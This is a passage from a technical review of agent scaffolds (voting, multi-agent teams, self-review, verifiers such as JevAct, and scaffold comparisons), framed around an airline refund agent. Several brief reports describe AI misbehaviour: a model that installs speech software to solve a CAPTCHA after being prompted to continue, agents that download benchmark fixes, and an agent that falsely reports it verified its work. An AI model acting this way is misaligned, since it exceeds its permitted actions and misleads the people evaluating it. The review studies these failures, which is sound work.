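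LEAD is expensive because it uses many more tokens than voting. For o4-mini with 13 pieces, it used about 7 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.5 million for voting. For GPT-5.2 with 17 pieces, it used 43.5 million, compared with about 2 million. LEAD accepts a wrong move if all the first answers agree on it. When a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, 17 answers will all agree on it about 17% of the time, but 70 answers will do so less than 0.1% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé knew from their error counts that false agreement would ruin the 17-piece test, so they used 70 answers there instead of 17. An airline would need similar counts from its own test cases to choose this number.

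LEAD also never takes back a move it has accepted. It makes a wrong move less likely but, like MAKER, can't recover from one.

#### A cheaper remedy

A line of code that counts the cells in a position may be a much simpler way to catch many of these errors, since a missing or extra piece changes the count. MAKER's format check similarly required each of the 20 disks to appear exactly once. Pushkin and Abbé did not include such a check in their voting method, so their results don't show how MAKER itself would have done on Checkers Jumping. Their doubt that discarding suspicious replies would remove systematic errors in general is reasonable, because a wrong answer can look normal. Both OpenAI models also ran at low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have made some of the hard steps easy.

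Before paying for votes, an airline can test the model 20 times on each of a few hundred past decisions, such as which compensation rule applies, to find the hard steps. A vote will remove most of the remaining errors on steps the model usually gets right. If the model usually makes the same mistake on a step, the airline needs a clearer instruction, a rule in code or an employee for that step.

### Teams of agents with different roles

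Every call in MAKER has the same job. Many companies instead build teams of agents in which one plans, another searches and a third writes. The argument for them is that each agent can focus on its part and that several can work at once. But each agent's context contains only part of what has happened, and the messages between agents use tokens and can omit information.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

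- In an independent team, three agents work separately, and software joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work among three agents and checks their results before combining them.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for several rounds until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the agents message each other.

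Kim and colleagues tested these five arrangements on six benchmarks with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for 260 configurations. They kept the tools and task instructions the same and aimed to give every arrangement the same amount of computation. The table shows average success rates. Three of the figures for independent teams are approximate because they report some results only as a percentage change.

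| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
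| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

Teams did much better than a single agent at financial analysis and much worse at PlanCraft. Decentralised teams did slightly better at web research (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%). The average relative change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was close to zero.

The runs suggest why the results differ so much. In analysing a merger, one agent could study the news and regulation, another the company's official filings and a third the effects on its operations, while a single agent had to do each in turn. A single agent made a wall in Minecraft in three steps: it looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. The centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, though only the third agent's work was necessary.

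Most refunds are more like the Minecraft task. The agent has to identify the customer before it looks at the booking, and it needs the booking to know which rule applies. But a claim with ten receipts in four languages might be worth splitting.

#### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But each combination had only 20 tasks, so a typical success rate was uncertain by about 20 percentage points. In the regression behind the rule, the term that produces the threshold is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks.

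The pattern could also arise partly by chance. If a single agent is lucky in a test, its score is too high and the team's measured gain over it is too small. If it is unlucky, the reverse happens. Teams will then seem to help weak agents and hurt strong ones, even if teamwork has the same effect on both. To avoid this, a tester can measure the single agent's ability on different tasks from those used to measure the gain.

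#### Errors amplified 17 times

Kim and colleagues report that, compared with a single agent, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often, because a single agent already fails on about half the tasks.

The figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many tasks failed. The estimates are based on an analysis of the tokens in the run records, but Kim and colleagues give no formula, which makes the figures hard to check or compare with other studies. They also use one value for each kind of team on all six benchmarks.

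The differences are much smaller when measured by failed tasks. In the study's summary of success rates, the single agent fails 53.4% of the time, centralised teams 53.7%, and independent teams 63.0%, or about 1.2 times as often as the single agent. The amplification figure also had no significant effect on success once the regression included the other measures of coordination.

The comparison supports checking agents' work before combining it. It is not evidence against MAKER's voting, which also uses independent calls, because the independent teams never voted, so one agent's mistake went into the joint answer unchecked.

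### A team that serves customers

Unlike these six benchmarks, τ²-bench involves a customer, played by another model. It is a successor to τ-bench, with airline, retail and telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, for example to change phone settings. Yang and Shi (2026) tested a team of agents on τ²-bench in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*

The team had three agents running on the same model. An orchestrator planned the work and talked to the customer, a second agent read and changed the database, and a third advised on company policy. For comparison, a single agent did everything. Each setup ran three times on 50 tasks in each area. The team could write up to four times as many tokens per conversation as the single agent used in a conversation of 75th-percentile length. The single agent had no token limit.

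The table shows the success rate of the single agent, followed by that of the team.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 42.7% → 45.3% | 68.0% → 44.7% | 32.7% → 19.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74.7% → 58.0% | 76.0% → 48.0% | 77.3% → 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 78.7% → 62.7% | 77.3% → 41.3% | 34.0% → 12.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% → 55.3% | 80.0% → 25.3% | 91.3% → 10.7% |

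The team was clearly worse in 11 of these 12 comparisons, and GPT-5 nano's small gain on the airline tasks could be due to chance. The 45% rule predicted that the team would help in the two telecom tests where the single agent succeeded about a third of the time, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. The results varied too much between areas to show whether teams help less as models improve.

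Running out of tokens accounted for about three quarters of the average loss. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit in the three tests where the single agent was weakest, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's team matched the single agent on the telecom tasks but used 5.5 times as many tokens. GPT-5 nano's team still lost by 10 points on telecom and roughly tied on airline.

An airline might accept a slower, more expensive team if it made fewer wrong changes to the database. The policy adviser should have helped with that. Over 1,950 conversations each, including a test with a small Qwen model, wrong changes caused 43 failures for the team and 55 for the single agent, a difference too small to rule out chance. But the team failed to make any required change 268 times, compared with 126 for the single agent.

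#### A flaw in the design

The team was seriously handicapped because its orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, which only the database agent had. As a result, 13% of its orders to change something named a tool that did not exist, and the database agent refused or diverted 41%. The database agent carried out only a quarter of the orders exactly as written, although Yang and Shi had set a minimum of 90% in advance. In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the tool descriptions raised this to 13 of 18 orders, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with that change.

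The results are therefore stronger evidence against this particular team than against teams in general, and a better-designed team might lose much less. They do show a typical drawback of dividing the work, which is that each agent can lack information that another has.

Yang and Shi also gave a single agent that could see the tools the same routine of planning and review, under the same token limit as the team. On the telecom tasks with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, this agent succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the team. The extra planning did no harm there, so the team's lower success rate came from dividing the work, hiding the tool descriptions, or both.

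The choice of simulated customer also mattered. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead of GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano's team beat the single agent on the airline tasks by 10 points. This was the study's only clear gain for a team, and it may be a fluke because the researchers made many comparisons. The six models were all fairly small, so the experiment doesn't show how a team of today's strongest models would perform.

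### Comparisons on an equal budget

A team of agents usually makes more model calls than a single agent, so it can perform better simply because it uses more compute. A fair comparison gives the single agent the same amount of compute, which it could use to reason for longer or to make several attempts and take a vote.

Kim and colleagues tried to equalise the work done by teams and single agents by matching the average number of reasoning tokens and the maximum number of rounds. Yang and Shi point out that the match was loose because no limit applied to individual runs. The centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns and the single agents 7.2. The teams' extra work may therefore explain part of their gain in financial analysis, but it can't explain their losses in PlanCraft.

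Yang and Shi summarise two other 2026 studies that examined cost more closely. Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens for questions that require several facts. The single agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest. Jwalapuram and colleagues compared automatically designed teams with a simple vote among five answers from one model. The teams mostly did worse and cost up to ten times as much, but they did better on one set of difficult mathematics questions.

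These comparisons concern average success, but an airline may care more about whether the agent makes the same decision every time. Voting can improve consistency when errors vary from one attempt to the next. Dividing roles among agents doesn't inherently do this, and each message between them gives two runs another chance to diverge. None of these studies reports whether teams succeed more consistently when they repeat the same task.

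Mixing models may overcome some of the limits of voting, since models from different companies failed on different steps of Checkers Jumping. If GPT-5.2 usually gets a step wrong and another model usually gets it right, a vote that includes both is more likely to be right than a vote among GPT-5.2 calls alone. Pushkin and Abbé suggest this but did not test it. Kim and colleagues tested mixed teams on web research, usually combining a stronger and a weaker model from the same company. On average, decentralised teams scored 2 points higher than a team made up only of the stronger model, and centralised teams scored 12.6 points lower. Those teams divided up or debated a whole research task, so the results are weak evidence about mixed votes on a single step. An airline could test such a vote on its past decisions by counting how often two models make the same mistake.

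## Checking and correcting actions before they count

When most of the identical calls in a vote make the same error, the vote can't remove it, but a check can if the checker doesn't make that error too. At a refund desk, the check also has to come before the payment.

Before the refund agent issues a $300 certificate, the scaffold can ask the same model to review the decision, or give another model the policy and the conversation and ask for its verdict. It can also run a test that doesn't depend on a model, such as a few lines of code that look up the customer's membership, insurance and cabin class in the database. For other tasks, the test might be a compiler, which rejects invalid code, or a simulator, which shows where a robot's plan would end.

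### Misses and false alarms

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 decisions and 100 of them are wrong. A checker with a 20% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would approve 20 of the wrong decisions and reject 45 of the 900 right ones. Of the 875 decisions it approves, 97.7% would be right, compared with 90% before the check.

If the checker misreads the policy in the same way as the agent, it still rejects 5% of the right decisions but approves 95 of the 100 wrong ones. It rejects 50 decisions in total, and 90% of those it approves are right, the same share as without the check.

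In general, if a share a of the agent's decisions are right, the miss rate is m and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of approved decisions that are right is

a(1 − f) / (a(1 − f) + (1 − a)m)

This is higher than a only if m is less than 1 − f, meaning the checker approves a larger share of right decisions than of wrong ones. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the improvement the verifier gain. It is 7.7 percentage points for the first checker and zero for the second.

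Retries can cancel this gain. If the agent gets a request wrong every time, and the checker has an independent 20% chance of missing each error, a wrong decision has a 49% chance of getting through within three attempts. The scaffold should therefore pass the case to an employee after one or two rejections.

### Models that review their own work

Self-review looked very effective in early results. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had an agent write a short note after each failed attempt about what had gone wrong, then added the note to the context of the next attempt. In ALFWorld, a text game that simulates household chores, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts, 22 percentage points more than when it retried without notes.

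But the agent had help judging its work. The game signalled when a task was complete, and a simple rule stopped any attempt that repeated an action without effect or went past 30 actions. On a set of factual questions, a check against the correct answer determined whether the agent should try again. The agent could also reset the household before each new attempt, whereas a refund agent can't start over after it has paid.

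Shinn and colleagues tested how much feedback matters on 50 hard programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% of them without help. It solved 68% when it wrote its own tests, ran them and made notes on the failures, but only 52% when it made notes without running any tests. Each result differs from the unaided score by only four problems, which is weak evidence on its own. The quality of the tests also mattered. On one set of Python problems, only 1.4% of the programs that passed GPT-4's tests were wrong, and the method raised GPT-4's success rate from 80% to 91%. On another set, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, and the success rate fell from 80% to 77%.

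Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, removed the outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after it reviewed its answers once, and to 89.0% after a second review. GPT-3.5 initially answered 75.8% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 89.7% when the researchers used the answer key to stop it from changing right answers, but fell to 41.8% when it had to decide for itself whether to change an answer. An answer key is especially helpful with multiple-choice questions, because each rejection rules out an option.

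#### Whether newer models do better

On some tasks, newer models benefit from reviewing their work. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to reconsider their answers without outside feedback. In the logic puzzles, the model had to choose true or false for each variable so that a formula came out true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. The other questions in the table are multiple-choice and require expert knowledge. The last two columns give shares of all the questions.

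| Model | Puzzles solved, before → after review | Expert questions: wrong answers corrected | Expert questions: right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini Pro (two versions) | 97.0% → 100% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

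On the puzzles, the models corrected many wrong answers and changed almost no right ones. On the expert questions, Gemini Pro introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected. A refund agent would probably benefit from rechecking its arithmetic, but rechecking might also lead it to abandon a correct reading of an ambiguous rule.

Huang and colleagues compared a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 with a vote. With nine answers each, the vote scored 88% and the debate 83%. Stav and colleagues didn't compare a review with a vote that uses the same number of calls.

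Reasoning models often review their work without being asked, but the review rarely changes the result. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight such models wrote after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of these later passages confirmed the existing answer, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The extra reasoning used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

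This count leaves out errors that a model notices before it reaches its first answer. Models can correct some of those. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that even models without special reasoning training could recover.

Huang and colleagues' result therefore no longer holds as a general rule, but asking a strong model to recheck its answer still adds little on many tasks. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, found that both internal and external correction helped, but that methods using outside sources gave more stable results.

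### A second model as the judge

A different model may catch errors that the first misses in its own work. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 openly available models and nine sets of problems. Checking helped least when models checked their own answers, somewhat more when they checked answers from related models, and most when they checked answers from other model families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers.

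Training Qwen models to reason made them much better at solving problems and at checking answers from other model families, but also more likely to approve their own mistakes. Lu and colleagues suggest that such models have already done most of the checking they can while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for older models.

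Part of the gap in verifier gain arises because a strong model makes few errors, so checking its own answers can improve them only a little, while weaker models from other families leave more room for improvement. The rise in wrongly accepted answers is better evidence of shared blind spots. An airline should therefore choose a judge by testing it on the mistakes the airline's own agent makes, rather than by how well the judge does the task.

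The usefulness of checking also depends on the task. Models were more useful for checking Sudoku, logic and mathematics than factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. For example, a second model can easily confirm that three passengers at $100 each comes to $300, but deciding whether a customer's insurance covers a family illness is as hard for it as it was for the agent.

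### Letting the model propose and a verifier decide

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which a language model does not make the final decision. The model proposes a plan and translates it into the form the checking software requires. Critics then examine the plan. Hard critics are programs that test whether it is correct, for example whether each action is possible at that point. Soft critics, which can be language models, judge qualities such as style. If a hard critic rejects the plan, the software combines the criticisms into a new prompt and the model tries again.

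A verifier is sound if it never approves an incorrect plan. With a sound verifier, the loop returns only correct plans, however poor the model is. But it can't return a plan that the model never proposes, so with a weak model it will often return nothing.

The claim that language models can't plan was based on models such as GPT-4. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reported that OpenAI's first reasoning models proposed better plans and seemed to gain more from a verifier's feedback. The case for using a verifier still holds when models plan well, because even a good planner's plans aren't guaranteed to be correct.

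#### The reliability of the model and of the system

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) compared the two kinds of checker in Blocksworld, where a plan must rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern. GPT-4 had up to 15 attempts at each of 100 problems.

| Who checks the plan | Problems ending with a valid plan |
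|---|---|
| Nobody (one attempt) | 40 |
| GPT-4 | 55 |
| A sound validator | 88 |

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) uses these figures to separate the reliability of a model from that of the system around it. GPT-4's reliability as a planner is 40%, the share of its first plans that are valid, while 88% is the reliability of the whole loop. To measure the model, a tester has to record what it proposed before any other component changed or rejected it. An airline needs both figures, since a good system score can hide the fact that the model has become worse and relies much more on its checks.

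The two systems also fail differently. With the validator, the 12 unsolved problems ended without an approved plan, so a robot would have done nothing. With GPT-4 as the checker, 45 problems ended with an invalid plan, and GPT-4 had approved 38 of them.

The 38 out of 45 that Samani and Atkeson treat as GPT-4's rate of accepting invalid plans is probably too high. Valmeekam and colleagues scored only the last plan for each problem, and the loop usually stopped because GPT-4 had just approved a plan. The score therefore leaves out nearly all of the about 250 earlier plans that GPT-4 rejected. A fair estimate of the miss rate would need to include every plan GPT-4 checked.

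If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, 15 attempts would have produced a valid plan for 99.95% of problems, by the pass@k formula. GPT-4 produced one for 88%, even with feedback between attempts, so it must have been much worse at some problems than at others. A verifier can block a model's systematic errors, but the model still has to produce the right answer.

The feedback didn't need to be detailed. On 50 problems, GPT-4 solved 74% when the validator reported only that a plan was invalid, and 86% when it reported either the first error or all of them. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) found that, on several kinds of problem, asking GPT-4 the same question until a sound verifier accepted the answer kept most of the benefit. In the same experiments, GPT-4 often rejected its own correct answers,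 whereas in Blocksworld it had accepted too many incorrect ones. A tester therefore has to measure both error rates on the task in question.

### Checking a customer service agent

Customer service has no complete validator, because a program can't tell what a customer wants. JevAct, presented in *Think Before You Act* (2026), combines code with a model's judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 first turns the company's policy into code and yes/no questions. Before the agent changes any record, the code checks facts in the database, such as how long ago the customer made the booking. A separate model called Kev, which gives probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text, answers the yes/no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the cancellation. If either finds a violation, JevAct discards the action and has the agent revise it.

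In telecom tasks, a further check runs when the agent is about to give up or transfer the customer to a human. It looks for troubleshooting steps that the agent hasn't tried.

The experiments tested eleven models, though not all of them on every benchmark. The table shows the share of τ²-bench tasks solved in all three runs (pass^3), without and with JevAct.

| Model | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|
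| GPT-4.1 | 36% → 46% | 11% → 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not tested | 19% → 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% → 76% | 39% → 81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 75% → 82% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48% → 44% | 28% → 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42% → 50% | 29% → 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74% → 76% | 58% → 82% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68% → 66% | 54% → 68% |

All eight models improved on the telecom tasks, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. On the airline tasks, four improved and two got worse. There were only 50 airline tasks, so a change of 2 points is a single task. On a third benchmark, which tests calls to software functions, pass^3 rose for all nine models, by between 0.1 and 9.6 points.

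The telecom result is less certain than it looks. It disappeared when a different model, gpt-oss-120b, played the customer. In that test, pass^3 changed by −1.8 points (95% interval −7.9 to +4.4). The developers had also used 74 of the 114 telecom tasks to decide which troubleshooting steps to leave out of the check.

Opus 4.6's pass^3 on telecom rose from 81% to 97% when a smaller version of Kev replaced the original, and DeepSeek's rose from 68% to 95%. But the two versions gave the same verdict on 97% of the 609 attempts to give up that both judged, and the smaller one was no more accurate overall. Something other than the quality of the checks must have changed the scores, and it may have affected the main comparison too.

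#### Why the checks helped

A rejected action also gives the agent a second chance, which could help even if the rejection were arbitrary. To test this, the developers rejected every change to the airline's records once, whether or not it was right. The content of the checks mattered for GPT-4.1, whose pass^3 rose from 26% to only 28% with arbitrary rejections but to 40% with the real checks. It apparently didn't matter for gpt-oss-120b, whose pass^3 rose from 32% to 42% with either kind of rejection.

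Most of GPT-4.1's gain on airline tasks came from checks written in ordinary code. In a single run of each task, it succeeded 50% of the time without checks, 57% with Kev's questions, 68% with the code and 72% with both. An airline could therefore get much of the benefit by writing its clearest rules as code.

JevAct can't guarantee that an agent follows the policy. After rejecting two versions of a change, the scaffold carries out the third without checking it. This stops the agent from getting stuck, but it also means that a forbidden change can go through if the agent keeps proposing it. For a payment, the airline should send the case to an employee instead.

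### What checks cost

A checker that rarely raises false alarms usually misses more errors. In a test on 260 proposed changes to airline records, Kev flagged only 2 of the 159 correct changes but caught 32 of the 101 incorrect ones. The telecom check was much more prone to false alarms. Of the troubleshooting steps it prompted agents to try, 38% were unnecessary, and in real use each would waste a customer's time.

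Code can also reject correct actions. The first version of JevAct's airline code rejected 11.3% of correct changes, partly because it sometimes treated an error message as a customer record. A round of repairs reduced this to 1.4%. The person or model that writes a validator can make mistakes, so the airline has to test its rules on past cases as carefully as it tests the agent.

Checks also take time and money. Each request to Kev took about 2.7 seconds on one graphics processor. Kev cost less than a fifth of a cent per airline task, compared with about two cents for GPT-4.1 as the judge. Revisions can cost more than the checks. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 used 28% more input tokens with JevAct than without it.

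Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often the agent errs and what an error costs. Suppose a wrong refund decision costs the airline $60, and an employee's review of a rejected decision costs $5. The first checker in the earlier example catches 80 errors in 1,000 decisions, which saves $4,800, and its 125 rejections cost $625 to review. If the agent made only one error in 1,000 decisions, the same checker would save $48 on average, and its rejections would cost about $254 to review. It would then be worth using only for actions in which a mistake costs more than about $320, such as large payments.

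Some policies can't be written as rules. Of the 101 incorrect changes in the JevAct test, 42 failed none of the questions derived from the policy. The policy specifies which flights an agent may change, but not which flight a customer meant. A code check also can't determine whether a customer's explanation for a missing document is believable.

Other tasks have no test that can be run in time. Samani and Atkeson describe a robot planner called KnowNo, which asks for help in such cases. The model scores several possible actions, and the system keeps those that score above a threshold set using past examples with known answers. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose. With a suitable threshold, the actions kept include the right one at least, say, 95% of the time, but this holds only while new requests resemble the past examples.

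A refund agent could use the same method to decide when to involve an employee. The airline would still need people to review a random sample of the cases the agent handled alone. Otherwise, as Samani and Atkeson point out, it would not notice if the agent became less reliable on those cases.

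## The same model in different scaffolds

Votes, teams and checks each change one part of a scaffold. A company choosing an agent usually has to pick between complete scaffolds, which differ in prompts, tools and context management all at once. Researchers measure this effect by running the same model on the same tasks in several scaffolds. Some have found differences of almost 30 percentage points, and others hardly any.

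### Gaps of up to 28 points

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on 139 of GAIA's research questions, with three attempts at each question. One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all running on the same model. The third had the model write a complete plan without using tools, then carry it out in a fresh context.

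The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater and 56% with ReAct. These scores exclude attempts that a software fault interrupted, mostly in the two planning scaffolds. When Starace counted those attempts as failures, the gap fell from 28 points to 14. Excluding them is fair only if they would have succeeded as often as the rest. They may have succeeded less often, because the fault occurred in fetching web pages, which difficult questions probably require more often.

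ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the 28 points combine the effects of tools and planning. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so tools can't explain the difference between their scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86% of the harder questions when it wrote a complete plan first and 75% with the planner, actor and rater. But on the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 23% when it wrote a complete plan first, clearly worse than in either of the other scaffolds.

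Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. With interrupted attempts excluded, this held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, and Starace rejected the prediction. But GPT-5.5, another strong model, had gaps of only 4 and 6 points. Gaps that small are little evidence that the scaffold matters, because the best score minus the worst is never negative, so chance alone produces a gap on average. For three identical scaffolds, the average gap would be about 1.7 times the standard deviation of a single score.

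Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off to control costs. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may partly replace that reasoning, so the gaps could be smaller at the settings people normally use.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows an even larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in interactive environments. It scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to the test's organiser, ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In the standard setup, Astra trails Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 79% according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Fable might also gain from a setup adapted to it, so Astra's 100% doesn't show which model is better.

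### Model rankings that reverse

Li and colleagues tested 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. They paired five models with four scaffolds that accept models from any company. They also ran GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex, and Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's, Claude Code. The table shows how many tasks two of the models solved, out of 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

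| | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | openJiuwen | PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 26 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 34 | 38 |

Claude solved five more tasks than GPT in OpenHands and 19 fewer in PI. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, and Claude's lead in OpenHands is less than one standard error, so chance could easily explain it. Chance could much less easily explain how far the difference between the models shifted from one scaffold to the other, which was 38 percentage points. That shift is about three standard errors if the tasks are independent, although it is also the most extreme of several such comparisons.

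For four of the five models, the best scaffold depended on the benchmark. The exception was Kimi K3, which did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 6 to 11 points. A company's own scaffold wasn't always the best for its model. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of them, and Codex never gave GPT its highest score.

#### Failure messages

To find out why, Li and colleagues read ten pairs of runs in which the same model attempted the same task in OpenHands and in PI. In 180 of 192 cases, the model responded to a failure without a prompt from the scaffold. It tried to diagnose the error or make a targeted fix in 133 cases, and this worked in 116 of them. The outcome usually depended on whether the scaffold reported the failure in a form the model could use.

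OpenHands stops a run when the same action keeps failing. Across the three benchmarks, it ended 55 runs this way, and only one of those runs scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, Kimi had repeatedly sent an editing command without one of its required parts. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and in 34 runs the agent waited for a final command that never finished.

In one task, Kimi had to move some text in an image. In both PI and openJiuwen, it started the image editor in a way that left the program waiting for input forever. PI never returned a message, and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline without a result. openJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out the cause, checked the image and finished the run in 11 minutes. This success was partly luck, because the stuck command had already saved the correct image.

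GPT-6 Astra did well in PI because it set its own time limits on more than half of its commands. A scaffold therefore helps most where it makes up for something the model does badly. If the airline's payment system stops responding, the scaffold should report to the refund agent that the payment's status is unknown, so the agent can check it before retrying.

Some of openJiuwen's other prompts were less useful. One is an instruction to check every requirement before finishing, but it did not decide the outcome of any pair that Li and colleagues read. In 35 of its 45 failures on Terminal-Bench 4 in openJiuwen, Kimi ended by reporting that it had verified everything.

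A scaffold can also raise a score in a way its owner may not want. In one task, a website required GPT-6 Astra to pass a test to prove it was human. The model stopped and asked the user for help in openJiuwen, PI and DeepSeek Harness. PI and DeepSeek Harness then ended the run with a score of zero. openJiuwen automatically prompted the model to continue, so the model installed speech recognition software, solved the audio version of the test and earned full marks.

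### The rerun as a yardstick

Scores nearly always differ between two scaffolds, and also between two runs of the same scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) therefore compares the score difference from each change of scaffold with the difference from a rerun. The study used seven models and three scaffolds that developers already use. Claude Code and OpenCode have long system prompts, specialised file tools and automatic shortening of the context. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and never shortens the context.

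The main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted its 45 hardest usable tasks, and four also attempted a larger set, of which 445 could be scored. In early runs with internet access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix 71% of the time, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network access except to the model.

No scaffold was best overall. On the 45 hard tasks, each of the three scaffolds came first with two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first with the seventh. The scaffolds' average success rates across all seven models were within 1.5 percentage points of each other. The table shows the differences on the larger set, in percentage points. A positive number means the first scaffold did better.

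| Model | Claude Code vs mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code vs OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent vs OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 | +2.9 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 | +7.9 | +9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |

For eight of these 12 comparisons, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within 5 points of zero. The other four all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2, even though one sends about 20 times as much introductory text with every step.

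The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show why reruns matter. In the first run, its scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant. A researcher who had done only the second run would probably have reported that OpenCode was better.

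#### Which tasks change

Scaffolds with similar averages could still solve different tasks. Liu and Han tested this by counting flips, which are tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. The table gives the median share of flips on the 45 hard tasks. It also gives the average similarity between the sets of files that two runs edited, where 1 means identical sets.

| | Rerun | Different scaffold | Different model |
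|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a changed result | 13% | 13% | 26% |
| Similarity of edited files | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Changing the scaffold had about the same effect as rerunning the same one, and a scaffold that did better on a task in one run did not tend to do better on it again. Liu and Han compared two scaffolds with a Qwen model on tasks where their results differed in both of two runs. The same scaffold did better both times on five tasks, and the better scaffold changed on seven. When they compared the two Qwen models in the same scaffold instead, the same model did better both times on 10 of 15 tasks.

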